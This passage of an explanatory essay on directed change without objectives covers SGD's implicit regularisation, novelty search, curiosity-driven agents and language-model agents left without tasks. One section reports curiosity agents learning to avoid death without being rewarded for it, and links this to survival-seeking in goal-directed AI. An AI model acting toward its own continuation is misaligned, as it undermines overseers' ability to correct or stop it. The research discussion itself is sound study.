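The drift ends where a² + b² is smallest on the curve. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. For each example, they take the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters and square its length, then average over the examples. This average measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters, and in the two-parameter model it equals a² + b².

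They call this quantity an implicit regulariser. A regulariser is a term that people add to a loss to favour simpler solutions, and this one is implicit because nobody added it. They prove that under label noise, a perfect fit is stable only if no nearby perfect fit has a lower value of the regulariser. Informally, they write that SGD "proceeds as though it is optimizing" the loss plus a small multiple of the regulariser.

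In one experiment, a small network was trained to draw a curve through a set of points. Without label noise, the curve's length settled at about 5.2. With it, the error first fell nearly to zero, and then the curve shortened to about 4.3 over a much longer period. Noise also made the starting point matter less. Five runs without it produced five different curves, while ten runs with it all produced simple ones.

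The drift can also make a network better at its task. In another experiment, the task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. Two training runs, one with label noise and one without, soon matched the measurements perfectly, but only the noisy run went on to recover the matrix.

Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to having two copies of each example, one labeled too high and one labeled too low, so no network can fit both. They suggest that any data hard enough to fit might cause a similar drift, even if no one adds noise on purpose.

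Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, note that the earlier proof covered only movements too small to affect a network's predictions. They proved that over a longer period, training comes close to a point where the loss plus a multiple of a similar regulariser levels off. The multiple is the learning rate times the variance of the noise, divided by the batch size.

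They also tested whether noise could move a network away from a bad solution. They started an image classifier at two settings that classified every training image correctly but did poorly on new images. The first got 76% of new images right. The second got only 48%, because the researchers had first made the network memorise random labels. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either setting, since a perfect fit leaves no error to correct. When the researchers flipped labels at random with probability 0.2, the network moved away from both. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training from a random start when it began at the first setting, and came within 1% of that accuracy when it began at the second.

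*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains why noise that averages zero produces a steady drift. The perfect fits are like the level floor of a valley. Noise keeps knocking the parameters up the sides, and the loss pulls them back. If the sides are steeper in some places than in others, the loss also pulls the parameters slightly along the valley, towards where the sides are gentler. The knocks to left and right cancel out, but the pull along the valley is in the same direction on both sides, and nothing opposes it.

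Li and colleagues also worked out that SGD takes on the order of 1/h steps to reach the floor and 1/h² steps to move along it. With h = 0.01, the first phase takes hundreds of steps and the second takes tens of thousands, which is why the second is easy to miss.

### Entropic forces

Recent work describes this push as an entropic force, a term from physics for a force that comes from random motion and disappears when the motion stops. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) illustrates it with a jittering particle in a valley like the one above. Where the sides curve upwards four times as strongly, the particle has half as much room to move, so in the long run it spends half as much time there. In training, the learning rate and batch size act like temperature, because larger steps and smaller batches make the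 jitter stronger.

Di Carlo and colleagues then measured the force in image classifiers. Two networks trained from different random starts usually end at different solutions, but an algorithm can find a path between them along which the loss stays low. They found that the loss curved upwards more strongly around the middle of such paths than at the ends. They placed networks at points along a path and continued training, returning each network to the path after every step. The networks moved towards the nearest end, and did so faster with smaller batches or a higher learning rate. The loss was slightly higher at the end than further in, so the last part of the movement increased it.

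Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, offer a formula for the combined effect of the loss and the noise. To a first approximation, SGD behaves like smooth descent on

loss + (h/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient).

They call this sum the entropic loss. In the two-parameter model with noise of ±1, the second term is (h/4)(a² + b²) on the curve. Smooth descent on it shrinks the imbalance by a fraction h² in the time of one step, which agrees with the exact calculation.

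The formula also explains why the gradients grew when Ziyin and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through training an image classifier. In the formula, a lower learning rate weakens the penalty on large gradients. If only the loss mattered, smaller steps should have let the network settle closer to a minimum, where gradients are small.

### When the noise favours sharper solutions

Researchers often say that SGD looks for flat solutions, meaning that the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from them. One can measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by adding up the curvature of the loss in every direction. The sharpness of the two-parameter model on its curve is a² + b², so the model does drift towards its flattest solutions.

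But this depends on the noise. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved the problem exactly for networks made of several layers of matrix multiplication, assuming that SGD minimises the entropic loss with a very small learning rate. The solution is the flattest one only if the noise is equally strong in every output and independent between outputs. Otherwise it is sharper, with no limit to how sharp it can be. Earlier proofs that label noise leads to flatness dealt with single-output networks, where the noise cannot differ between outputs.

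For example, suppose a two-layer network must copy its two inputs to its two outputs. If the noise is equal in both outputs, SGD settles where neither layer changes the overall size of the signal, and the sharpness is 8. If the noise in the second output is ten times as large as in the first, the formula gives a sharpness of 18.7. The first layer now multiplies the first input by about 0.38 and the second by about 1.19, and the second layer undoes both changes, so the outputs are the same as before. A network that started at the flattest solution would therefore move away from it, even though its task had not changed.

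Arditi and colleagues found that these scalings are proportional to the fourth root of the variance of the noise. In the example, the second output has 100 times the variance of the first, and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2, which is roughly the ratio of 1.19 to 0.38. The scalings in their trained networks closely matched this rule.

Uneven noise also led to sharper solutions when Xu and colleagues trained other kinds of networks, including transformers, the design behind most language models. They suggest that ordinary text has uneven noise, since a word like "the" is much easier to predict than a noun or verb. When they switched from SGD to gradient descent on all the data at once in one run, which removed the randomness of the batches, the sharpness stopped rising.

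Besides noise, the direction depends on how the network's parameters are set up and on the rule for updating them. Arditi and colleagues studied networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. When they wrote the matrix for each correction as a product of two matrices, the corrections shrank to zero during training. They did not shrink to zero in the original version, although both versions could compute exactly the same functions. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) reports that Adam, a popular update rule that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, reduces a different measure of sharpness than SGD does.

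### Is the regulariser a hidden criterion?

A defender of the four-step argument could claim this case as a success. With its error at zero, the network seemed to have nothing left to reduce, but it kept changing in one direction, and mathematicians then found a quantity that it was reducing.

If the hidden criterion is flatness, the claim fails, because uneven noise makes the same procedure move towards sharper solutions. A better candidate for the defender is the second term of the entropic loss, which is the average squared length of the batch gradient. Reducing it leads to flatter solutions under even noise and sharper ones under uneven noise, so this one criterion accounts for both. Ziyin and colleagues themselves write that learning algorithms prefer solutions with the smallest fluctuations in the gradient.

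SGD never calculates this average, however. It calculates the gradient for one batch, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. It doesn't compare the fluctuations at two settings or undo a step because of where it led. It drops no variation, so step 1 of the argument is false for the drift.

The intervention test gives the same answer. In the two-parameter model, we can make the noise depend on the values of a and b, so that it is only ±0.1 at a = 4, b = 0.25 and grows to ±1 as a and b become equal. The average squared gradient is then about 0.01 × 16 = 0.16 at the start and 1 × 2 = 2 at the balanced point. A system with the objective of keeping its gradients small would now stay away from the balanced point. But the formula for the imbalance holds for noise of any size, whatever the noise depends on. The model still drifts toward the balanced point,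 though it starts out about a hundred times more slowly than before, and its average squared gradient there is about 12 times as large as at the start.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* describes the general reason. SGD moves as if it were reducing a measure of sharpness that depends on the noise, but its steps don't account for how the noise will change as the parameters move.

When the noise varies from place to place, the drift may not reduce any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues built a small example with six parameters in which ordinary SGD, with no added label noise, moves round a circle of equally good solutions. At each point on the circle, a different parameter starts to jitter and pushes the system on to the next. They showed this in a simulation, and Li and colleagues then proved that a similar system, which they compare to an electric motor, goes round forever at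 a constant speed. No function of the present state can keep falling all the way round, just as with the population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Something like this may also happen in practice, since *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) reports signs of loops in the training of deep networks.

The implicit regulariser is therefore a useful as-if objective. Someone who knows the noise, the update rule and the arrangement of the parameters can use it to predict which of many equally good solutions a network will drift towards. But it is approximate. In one of the runs in *Neural Thermodynamics*, the fluctuations in the gradient eventually grew instead of shrinking, which Ziyin and colleagues attribute to effects that their formula leaves out. Arditi and colleagues also found mismatches in some cases where both the inputs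 and the noise were uneven, and they say nobody yet knows in general when the approximation is reliable.

The defender can also reply that SGD has an objective, which is to reduce the loss. If someone changes the correct output of the two-parameter model from 1 to 2, the product ab moves to 2. So the system does have a goal, and the drift may be a side effect of it.

The drift continues without that goal, though. We can remove the label and the loss, keep the two update rules, and toss a fair coin at each step to set r to +1 or −1. The product ab now wanders, because nothing holds it at 1. But however the coin lands, a² − b² still shrinks by exactly one part in 10,000 at every step, so it halves in 6,931 steps.

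## Novelty search: looking for solutions without an objective

A network can drift long after training has met its objective, but someone still gave it that objective. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes novelty search, a method that deliberately leaves the objective out. It breeds robots for doing something new, whether or not that brings them closer to solving the task. On some hard tasks, it succeeds far more often than a search that aims at the solution.

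### The algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes new candidates by copying the best ones with random changes. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. Novelty search changes only the score. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments each candidate is a neural network that controls a robot, and the algorithm works like this:

1. Run the robot and record a short description of its behaviour. In a maze, the description is the position where the robot ends up.
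2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Score the candidate x by its average distance from these neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ: ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]/k.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Breed the candidates with the highest scores, and repeat.

In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance between two end positions. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours ended 1, 2 and 2 units away scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. If they ended 10, 10 and 20 units away, it scores 200. The score for a place falls as more robots end there, so the program keeps breeding from robots that went somewhere else.

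### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two simulated mazes. The robot had six sensors that measured its distance to the walls and four that showed the direction of the goal, and it had a fixed time to reach the goal. They compared three ways of choosing which networks to breed, keeping everything else the same. Novelty search used the score above, goal-based search used the robot's final distance from the goal, and random selection did not depend on what the robot did.

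Both mazes have dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the hard maze, the only route to the goal first takes a robot through places much further away.

| Method | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Goal-based search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the medium maze, goal-based search needed about three times as many trials as novelty search (56,334 against 18,274 on average). In a separate task with simulated two-legged robots, those produced by novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for those bred to walk as far as possible. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reported a similar pattern in harder mazes. In the hardest one, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, while goal-based search and random search never did.

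Lehman and Stanley conclude that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out. A score that rewards pulling will never lead to the solution. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective is, the less useful the score is for guiding the search.

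The maze results support only the narrower conclusion that goal-based search failed because straight-line distance is a bad measure of progress in a maze with dead ends. A score based on walking distance through the corridors would probably have worked, but the designer would already have to know the route to write one. Lehman and Stanley also warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". They argue that a search can use information other than progress towards its objective.

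### Who decides what is new?

Novelty search still selects by a criterion. Lehman and Stanley replaced the objective of reaching the end of the maze with a novelty score. They write that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty", and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) defines its goal the same way.

The designer's knowledge of the task also enters the search through the description of behaviour. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that the designer has to know which features of behaviour affect success, though not how they affect it. The robot's task in the maze is to reach a place, and the description records places. If it had recorded average speed instead, the program would have bred unusually fast and slow robots, with no pressure to spread them through the maze.

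Lehman and Stanley varied the description, and then the space, to see how much these choices matter in the hard maze:

- **More detail.** They recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, which makes 400 numbers per robot. Performance did not change significantly.
- **Less detail.** They divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Only the coarsest grids made much difference. The worst, with 16 squares, took about three times as many trials as usual.
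- **Distance from the goal.** They described each robot only by how far from the goal it ended. Novelty search now solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.
- **No outer walls.** They removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, and goal-based search in 2.

Kistemaker and Whiteson's analysis helps explain the difference between the grid and the distance from the goal. Treating two networks as identical saves effort if their descendants have similar prospects, but harms the search if they don't. Robots that end in the same small square of the grid are usually in similar situations. But two robots that end 10 units from the goal may be on opposite sides of a wall, one in a dead end and the other on the way out. Once the archive contains the robot in the dead end, the other no longer counts as new, and the program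 may lose the route out.

A bad description of behaviour can make novelty search worse than random sampling. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) counted how many distinct group behaviours each method discovered. With a hand-designed description, novelty search found 18% to 32% more behaviours than random sampling, depending on how the researchers grouped the results. When the description came from ResNet18, an image-recognition network, random sampling always found more.

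### Where the search goes

The direction of novelty search is easier to see in the whole collection of behaviours than in any one robot. Stephane Doncieux and colleagues argue in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019) that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. In the maze, this means a new robot is about equally likely to end up anywhere on the floor.

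This is very different from choosing networks at random. Suppose that the area around the goal makes up 1% of the floor, but only one random network in 100,000 gets there, because most spin on the spot or drive into the nearest wall. Reaching the goal would take about 100,000 tries on average if we picked random networks, but only about 100 if we could pick random end positions. Nobody can pick end positions directly, because the relation between a network and its behaviour is too complicated, but novelty search gradually approximates picking them at random. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) argues that the archive is important here because it counteracts the tendency to explore some regions more than others.

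The same arithmetic suggests why removing the walls made the search so much less effective. If the robots can reach an area 100 times as large, the goal takes up 0.01% of it, and even uniform sampling needs about 10,000 tries.

So an observer can predict that the robots will spread out, and that in an enclosed maze they will eventually stop spreading. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) makes a similar point about learning systems that seek out whatever they have encountered least often. Such a system ends up encountering everything equally often, and then its learning stagnates. If there are more things than it could ever encounter, what counts as rare depends entirely on how someone has grouped them.

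Some change may continue after the maze is full. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) suggest that novelty search keeps favouring networks whose offspring behave differently from their parents. Lehman and Stanley also expect complexity to rise, for a reason like Gould's wall. There are only so many simple behaviours, so once the search has used them up, anything new has to be more complicated. The novelty score doesn't measure variable offspring or complexity, so we couldn't predict either trend from the score alone.

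### A destination or a comparison with the past

Goal-based search and novelty search both keep some variations and drop others, but only novelty search scores each result by how much it differs from earlier ones. Goal-based search measures every result against the same fixed goal, so the hundredth robot to reach the goal scores as high as the first. Under novelty search, the first robot to get there scores high, but the hundredth scores very low because its result is no longer new.

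Novelty search passes the intervention test for novelty but fails it for reaching the goal. Moving the goal changes the score of every end position in goal-based search, but it doesn't change how novel the position is. Filling the archive with positions from the left half of the maze makes the right half more novel, so the program starts breeding robots that go there.

This score depends on history, as does the function U that Shah's twitching robot maximises. But U has no effect on the robot's twitching, whereas the novelty program calculates its score and uses it to choose which networks to breed. If the scores were different, it would choose different networks.

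A comparison with the past is enough for the four-step argument, so the archive and the score satisfy steps 1 and 2. Step 3 holds if the system is the whole program, but not if it is a single robot, whose network never calculates how novel the robot is. Whether step 4 holds depends on what counts as an objective. If an objective has to specify a destination, novelty search is a counterexample, because it has an internal criterion but no destination. If "ending up somewhere new" counts as an outcome, as it does under the definition used for the bacterium and the homeostat, step 4 holds.

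A defender should choose the second reading, but it makes the conclusion less informative. Builders who learn that their AI has a destination know what it will try to bring about, whereas learning only that it seeks novelty tells them that it will move away from what it has already done. To predict more, they need to know how it describes its own behaviour.

### Curious agents and the noisy television

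Experiments with curiosity in reinforcement learning give a reason to doubt that a rule that specifies no outcome is safer than one that does. A curious agent has a model that predicts what the agent will see after each action, and the agent's reward is the model's error. The model learns from experience, so familiar situations become predictable and stop producing reward.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. The agents received no information about the score or when a game had ended. In 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers encoded the screen, they still scored higher than an agent that moved at random. An agent playing *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. When agents trained this way controlled both sides in *Pong*,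 the rallies became so long that the software broke down.

In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, each hit leaves a pattern of bricks that is more complicated and harder to predict. Playing well is therefore a good way to find surprises. Burda and colleagues suggest that many games work like this because their designers keep players interested by putting new things along the path to success. Where novelty and success do not coincide, curiosity does not help, and in a few games the agents did worse than random play.

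The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Nobody had rewarded them for surviving, and they would presumably have sought death if it had led somewhere new. Still, comparing the present with the past was enough to produce the survival-seeking that Kenton and colleagues worry about in goal-directed AI.

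The description matters for curiosity too. When Burda and colleagues compared encodings, agents that had to predict every pixel on the screen did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Agents that predicted a compressed version of the screen did much better, even when an untrained network with random weights compressed it.

Curiosity of this kind has a well-known weakness, the noisy-television problem. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best possible prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. In an ordinary corridor, the error falls towards zero as the agent learns what the corridor looks like. From then on, the screen always gives the agent more reward than the corridor does.

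Burda and colleagues did not see this in the games, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms. They rewarded agents for reaching the far room, in addition to the curiosity reward. Agents without the curiosity reward never found the far room, while those with it typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that changed channel at random whenever the agent pressed a button. The agents learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the far room consistently.

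One early remedy is to reward the agent only when its errors shrink over time. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to the 1990s. The error on the random screen stays at 0.25, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. But an agent can make endless progress on things nobody cares about. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of a robot that keeps learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways.

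### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Zhang and colleagues argue that every formula for interestingness has this sort of loophole, and that a system rewarded for a high score will find it. They used a language model to judge interestingness instead. In one experiment, an agent in a simplified version of the game Minecraft could practise 15 useful tasks, 90 dull variations such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. The language model labelled some tasks as boring based on what the agent could already do, and the program made those tasks 1,000 times less likely to come up. The agent learned more than an agent guided by learning progress alone.

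In this case it is clear where the criterion comes from. Zhang and colleagues chose a language model because it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people say what they find interesting or dull. In the prompt, they also gave examples of good choices and stated that the agent's "ultimate goal" was to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible. A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), is even closer to novelty search. It finds the earlier tasks most similar to each new one, then uses a model instead of the distance formula to judge whether the new one is interestingly different.

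More recent systems get their criteria from the same two sources, human data and the researchers' instructions. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) says such models are increasingly used partly because they can represent what people find interesting. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a language model scores the novelty of artefacts by following written rules, one of which is to give no points to an artefact that repeats earlier themes. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), a language model helps to write new measures of how interesting a mathematical concept is, but the researchers still judge each measure by the concepts it helps to discover.

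Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how well such a judge matches human taste, using a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. Given a listed and an unlisted theorem from the same field, the model rated the listed one higher 76% of the time. A simple formula based on features such as proof length did so 78% of the time. The model did better than the formula on lists of famous theorems, which Gangloff attributes to the model having learned what mathematicians teach and survey. It was much weaker at telling a real theorem from dull variants of it, ranking the real one first in only 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing.

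Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a language model can estimate what a person would want to learn next, but a machine that learns differently might make more progress on something else.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model selects when nobody tells it what to look for. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing parents from a screen of 15 images. The site set no objective, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) credits this for the variety of its users' discoveries. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with a model that can interpret images, gave it minimal guidance, and let it breed and publish 2,000 pictures per run.

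The model's collections often contained dozens of near-copies of the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. They scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, barely above the 0.612 of collections bred entirely at random, while the human collection scored 0.681. The model also kept starting from the same few pictures, even when the researchers gave it a more varied set to start from by making every later choice in a session at random. Other models produced different styles, so the repeated choices depended on the model and not only on the set-up.

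This is good evidence of a preference, because the choices follow a ranking that stays the same when the options change. It is weaker evidence of an objective, because the researchers didn't vary the consequences of the model's choices. Either way, the builders left the objective out of the program and then added a judge with its own ranking.

Earle and colleagues made the collections more varied by giving the model up to 1,000 different personalities. They had a language model write these and told it to avoid concrete objectives. One personality was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay", and its part of the collection ended up full of almost identical reddish-brown squares.

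## Language-model agents given no task

The model that bred pictures for Earle and colleagues had little guidance, but it still had the task of choosing from each screen of pictures. Other researchers set no task. They build an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions it writes, and they tell the model it can do what it wants. If the four-step argument is right, such an agent should either change in no particular direction or turn out to have a goal that nobody gave it.

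Many of these agents have had predictable habits, which differ from one model to another. It is much harder to tell whether the habits express goals.

### Projects, experiments and theories

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". At the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note, which the program gave back to it at the start of the next. The agent could also store notes in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator, who answered but did not usually start conversations.

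Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups:

- **Projects (7 runs):** all three runs of GPT-5, all three of o3 and one of Grok 4.
- **Experiments on itself (4 runs):** two runs of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of Grok 4.
- **Theories about its own nature (7 runs):** all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Claude Sonnet 4 and one of Grok 4.

One o3 agent started with how ants find routes. It proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so in its last cycle it read through the code and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its description of itself. It then designed a second test with a vaguer prediction. An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether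 a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, then moved on to theories of consciousness and applied them to itself.

An agent that looks for bugs in its own code is comparing what the code does with what it should do. By then the o3 agent had an objective, at least within its project, that nobody had given it. We still need to explain why it started a project at all, and why o3 did so every time.

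Three of the six models got the same label in all three runs, which is more than would be expected by chance. If the 18 labels were shuffled randomly among the runs, a given model would have about a 1 in 11 chance of getting three matching labels.

But the set-up may have produced some of this agreement, because Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and near zero a model almost always picks the most probable word. Three runs from the same prompt are then closer to one sample repeated than to three independent samples. This can't be the whole explanation, since Grok 4 ran at zero and its three runs fell into three different groups.

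The prompt was not neutral either. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so an agent that did nothing would have disobeyed it. It also told the agent that it existed in cycles, which could lead it to reflect on what kind of thing it is.

The operator also had some influence. When the Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their interaction, the operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent concluded that finitude creates meaning. Opus agents sent the operator an average of 7.7 messages per run and Sonnet agents 8.3, so the operator had many chances to steer them. The o3 agents sent only 0.7, so the operator's influence can hardly explain their projects.

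### An office where nothing happens

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran agents without an operator. Each agent worked in one of four folders of files like those a public office might keep, such as the proposals and budget for a city's participatory budgeting round. Each folder contained problems that an attentive agent could find, such as gaps in the records. An agent could read and write files, run short programs, or stop. Nobody replied to it, no deadline passed, and no file changed unless the agent changed it.

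Keeping the files static makes it easier to tell where an action came from. In a real office, an agent that writes a report at its thirtieth step may be reacting to an email that arrived at its twenty-ninth, but no email arrives in the static folder. Every model starts with the same files, so if two models behave differently under the same prompt, the difference comes from the models or from chance, and repeated runs show how much of it is chance. The model is still not the only source of the behaviour, because each agent is responding to a prompt and files that people wrote.

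Kozachek and Srivastava tested ten models with four prompts in each folder. They ran each combination 15 times, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three of the prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want," "Explore the environment and decide what to do," and "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short summary of the files. The temperature was 0.7, so chance could affect the outputs more than in Szeider's runs.

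In 80.3% of the 1,800 open-ended runs, the agent was idle, meaning it wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. Agents still opened the office's records in 96.9% of open-ended runs, and over the whole experiment they spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files. One Mistral agent behaved predictably but without direction, repeating the same actions for 50 turns and at the end reopening the introductory file it had opened at the start.

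Only 18.7% of open-ended runs produced a file or a task that the agent had set itself. The rate ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, although about half of Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate, such as a file containing "hello world".

The wording of the open-ended prompt mattered less than the choice of model. Kozachek and Srivastava later tried a prompt closer to what an office worker might write, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Among the nine models run as before, 19% of runs produced something, compared with 17% under the original open-ended prompts. Giving the agents a definite task had a far larger effect. When the prompt asked for a summary, 86% of runs produced something, though the agents read the records in only half of them.

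These agents seem much less active than Szeider's, but an agent that spent 50 turns theorising about itself without writing a file would count as idle here. The two experiments also used mostly different models, and many of Kozachek and Srivastava's are small. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both, wrote a file with checkable content in about half of its open-ended runs. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was idle in only 10% of runs when told to see what needed doing, while the other nine models were idle in about 87%. Kozachek and Srivastava ran Sonnet 4.5 through a coding tool, which may explain part of the gap, but the overall idle rate of 80% is probably a poor guide to more capable models.

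Some of the idle agents may have been waiting for someone to give them instructions. They had no way to ask a question, and the agent wrote that it needed an instruction in 32.4% of open-ended runs. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 62%.

Agents on a blank computer have even less to respond to. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (2026), Ou, a software engineer, let agents choose a goal on a clean machine, carry it out, and then choose another based on what the last round had left behind. Over 42 rounds, Claude built and extended a version of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells live, spread and die. OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list app. Ou restarted the experiment several times on a fresh machine, and each model chose the same theme every time, though Claude sometimes changed the programming language. The report is informal, but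 the pattern resembles Szeider's, and Ou could soon predict the direction in which the programs grew.

### Copies of a model in conversation

In some experiments, a model has only a copy of itself to respond to. In 2025 Anthropic connected two instances of its model Claude Opus 4 and, Nautilus reported, gave them opening prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments, says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of the conversations followed the same course. They turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, moved on to escalating gratitude, and ended in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, with messages reduced to symbols or near-silence.

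Later Claude models ended up on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations per model. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was consciousness (about 72% of conversations), for Claude Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (50%), and for Claude Opus 4.6 "performativity" (46%). Mythos Preview repeatedly raised uncertainty about its own consciousness, according to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*. *Section 7* of the system card notes reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to finish.

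Other companies' models have their own end states. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), copies of many models talked for 30 turns from five open-ended openings. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed systems and then kept refining them, while copies of Grok drifted into word salad.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured this more carefully, although they assigned the topics. Copies of a model debated 20 controversial questions for 20 turns each, and software turned every message into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content. The conversations started similar and then separated by model. For each of the eight models compared, the final messages were closer to one another than to those of any other model. The pattern also appeared when the copies were told to discuss the topic instead of taking sides.

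Ko and Geiping then paired different models and scored how far each moved from the end state it reaches with a copy of itself (0) toward its partner's usual end state (1). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. So a model's end state also depends on its partner, though some models shift much less than others.

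In the newest test of this kind, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, 2026) had each of seven models talk to itself in five conversations of 60 messages. Four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5) reached the spiritual or symbolic stages in the first half and stayed there, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which stage each conversation had reached. The researchers gave questionnaires to two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but did not have them talk to themselves.

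Scott Alexander's explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) is that a model may have a slight bias towards a subject, too small to notice in one reply, which grows when the model keeps building on its own output. Suppose the odds that a message is about consciousness start at 1 to 99, and each message raises the odds for the next by 10%. A user who asks a single question will almost never see the bias, but after 49 messages the odds are better than even. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests another contributing factor, which is that two partners who keep agreeing will move towards claims that are hard to contradict, such as "everything is one".

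If Alexander is right, this is directed change without selection. Every message stays in the conversation, and nothing compares where different replies would lead. The model does choose each word from many possible ones, as a defender of step 1 could point out, but on this account it chooses according to the text so far. Its bias therefore acts like the walker's bent coin, except that it gets stronger as the conversation goes on.

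### Agents told that they have no goals

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks in a much busier environment. The agents had memories, internet accounts and a budget, and the program activated them at intervals whether or not anyone had written to them. At first, almost all their posts on the chat service Discord came within 15 minutes of someone else's message, and they started very little themselves.

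The agents' instructions had encouraged their early inactivity. Masumori and colleagues had started from existing software whose default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant, included the line "You have no independent goals", and discouraged it from speaking unless addressed. In late April the team removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life instead. They also changed the labels in the agents' records from Assistant and User to Self and Other. Self-initiated messages then rose steeply and eventually outnumbered replies. Masumori and colleagues changed other things during the same weeks and say that they cannot separate the effects. Still, given the original instructions, the early inactivity is weak evidence about what agents do when free to act.

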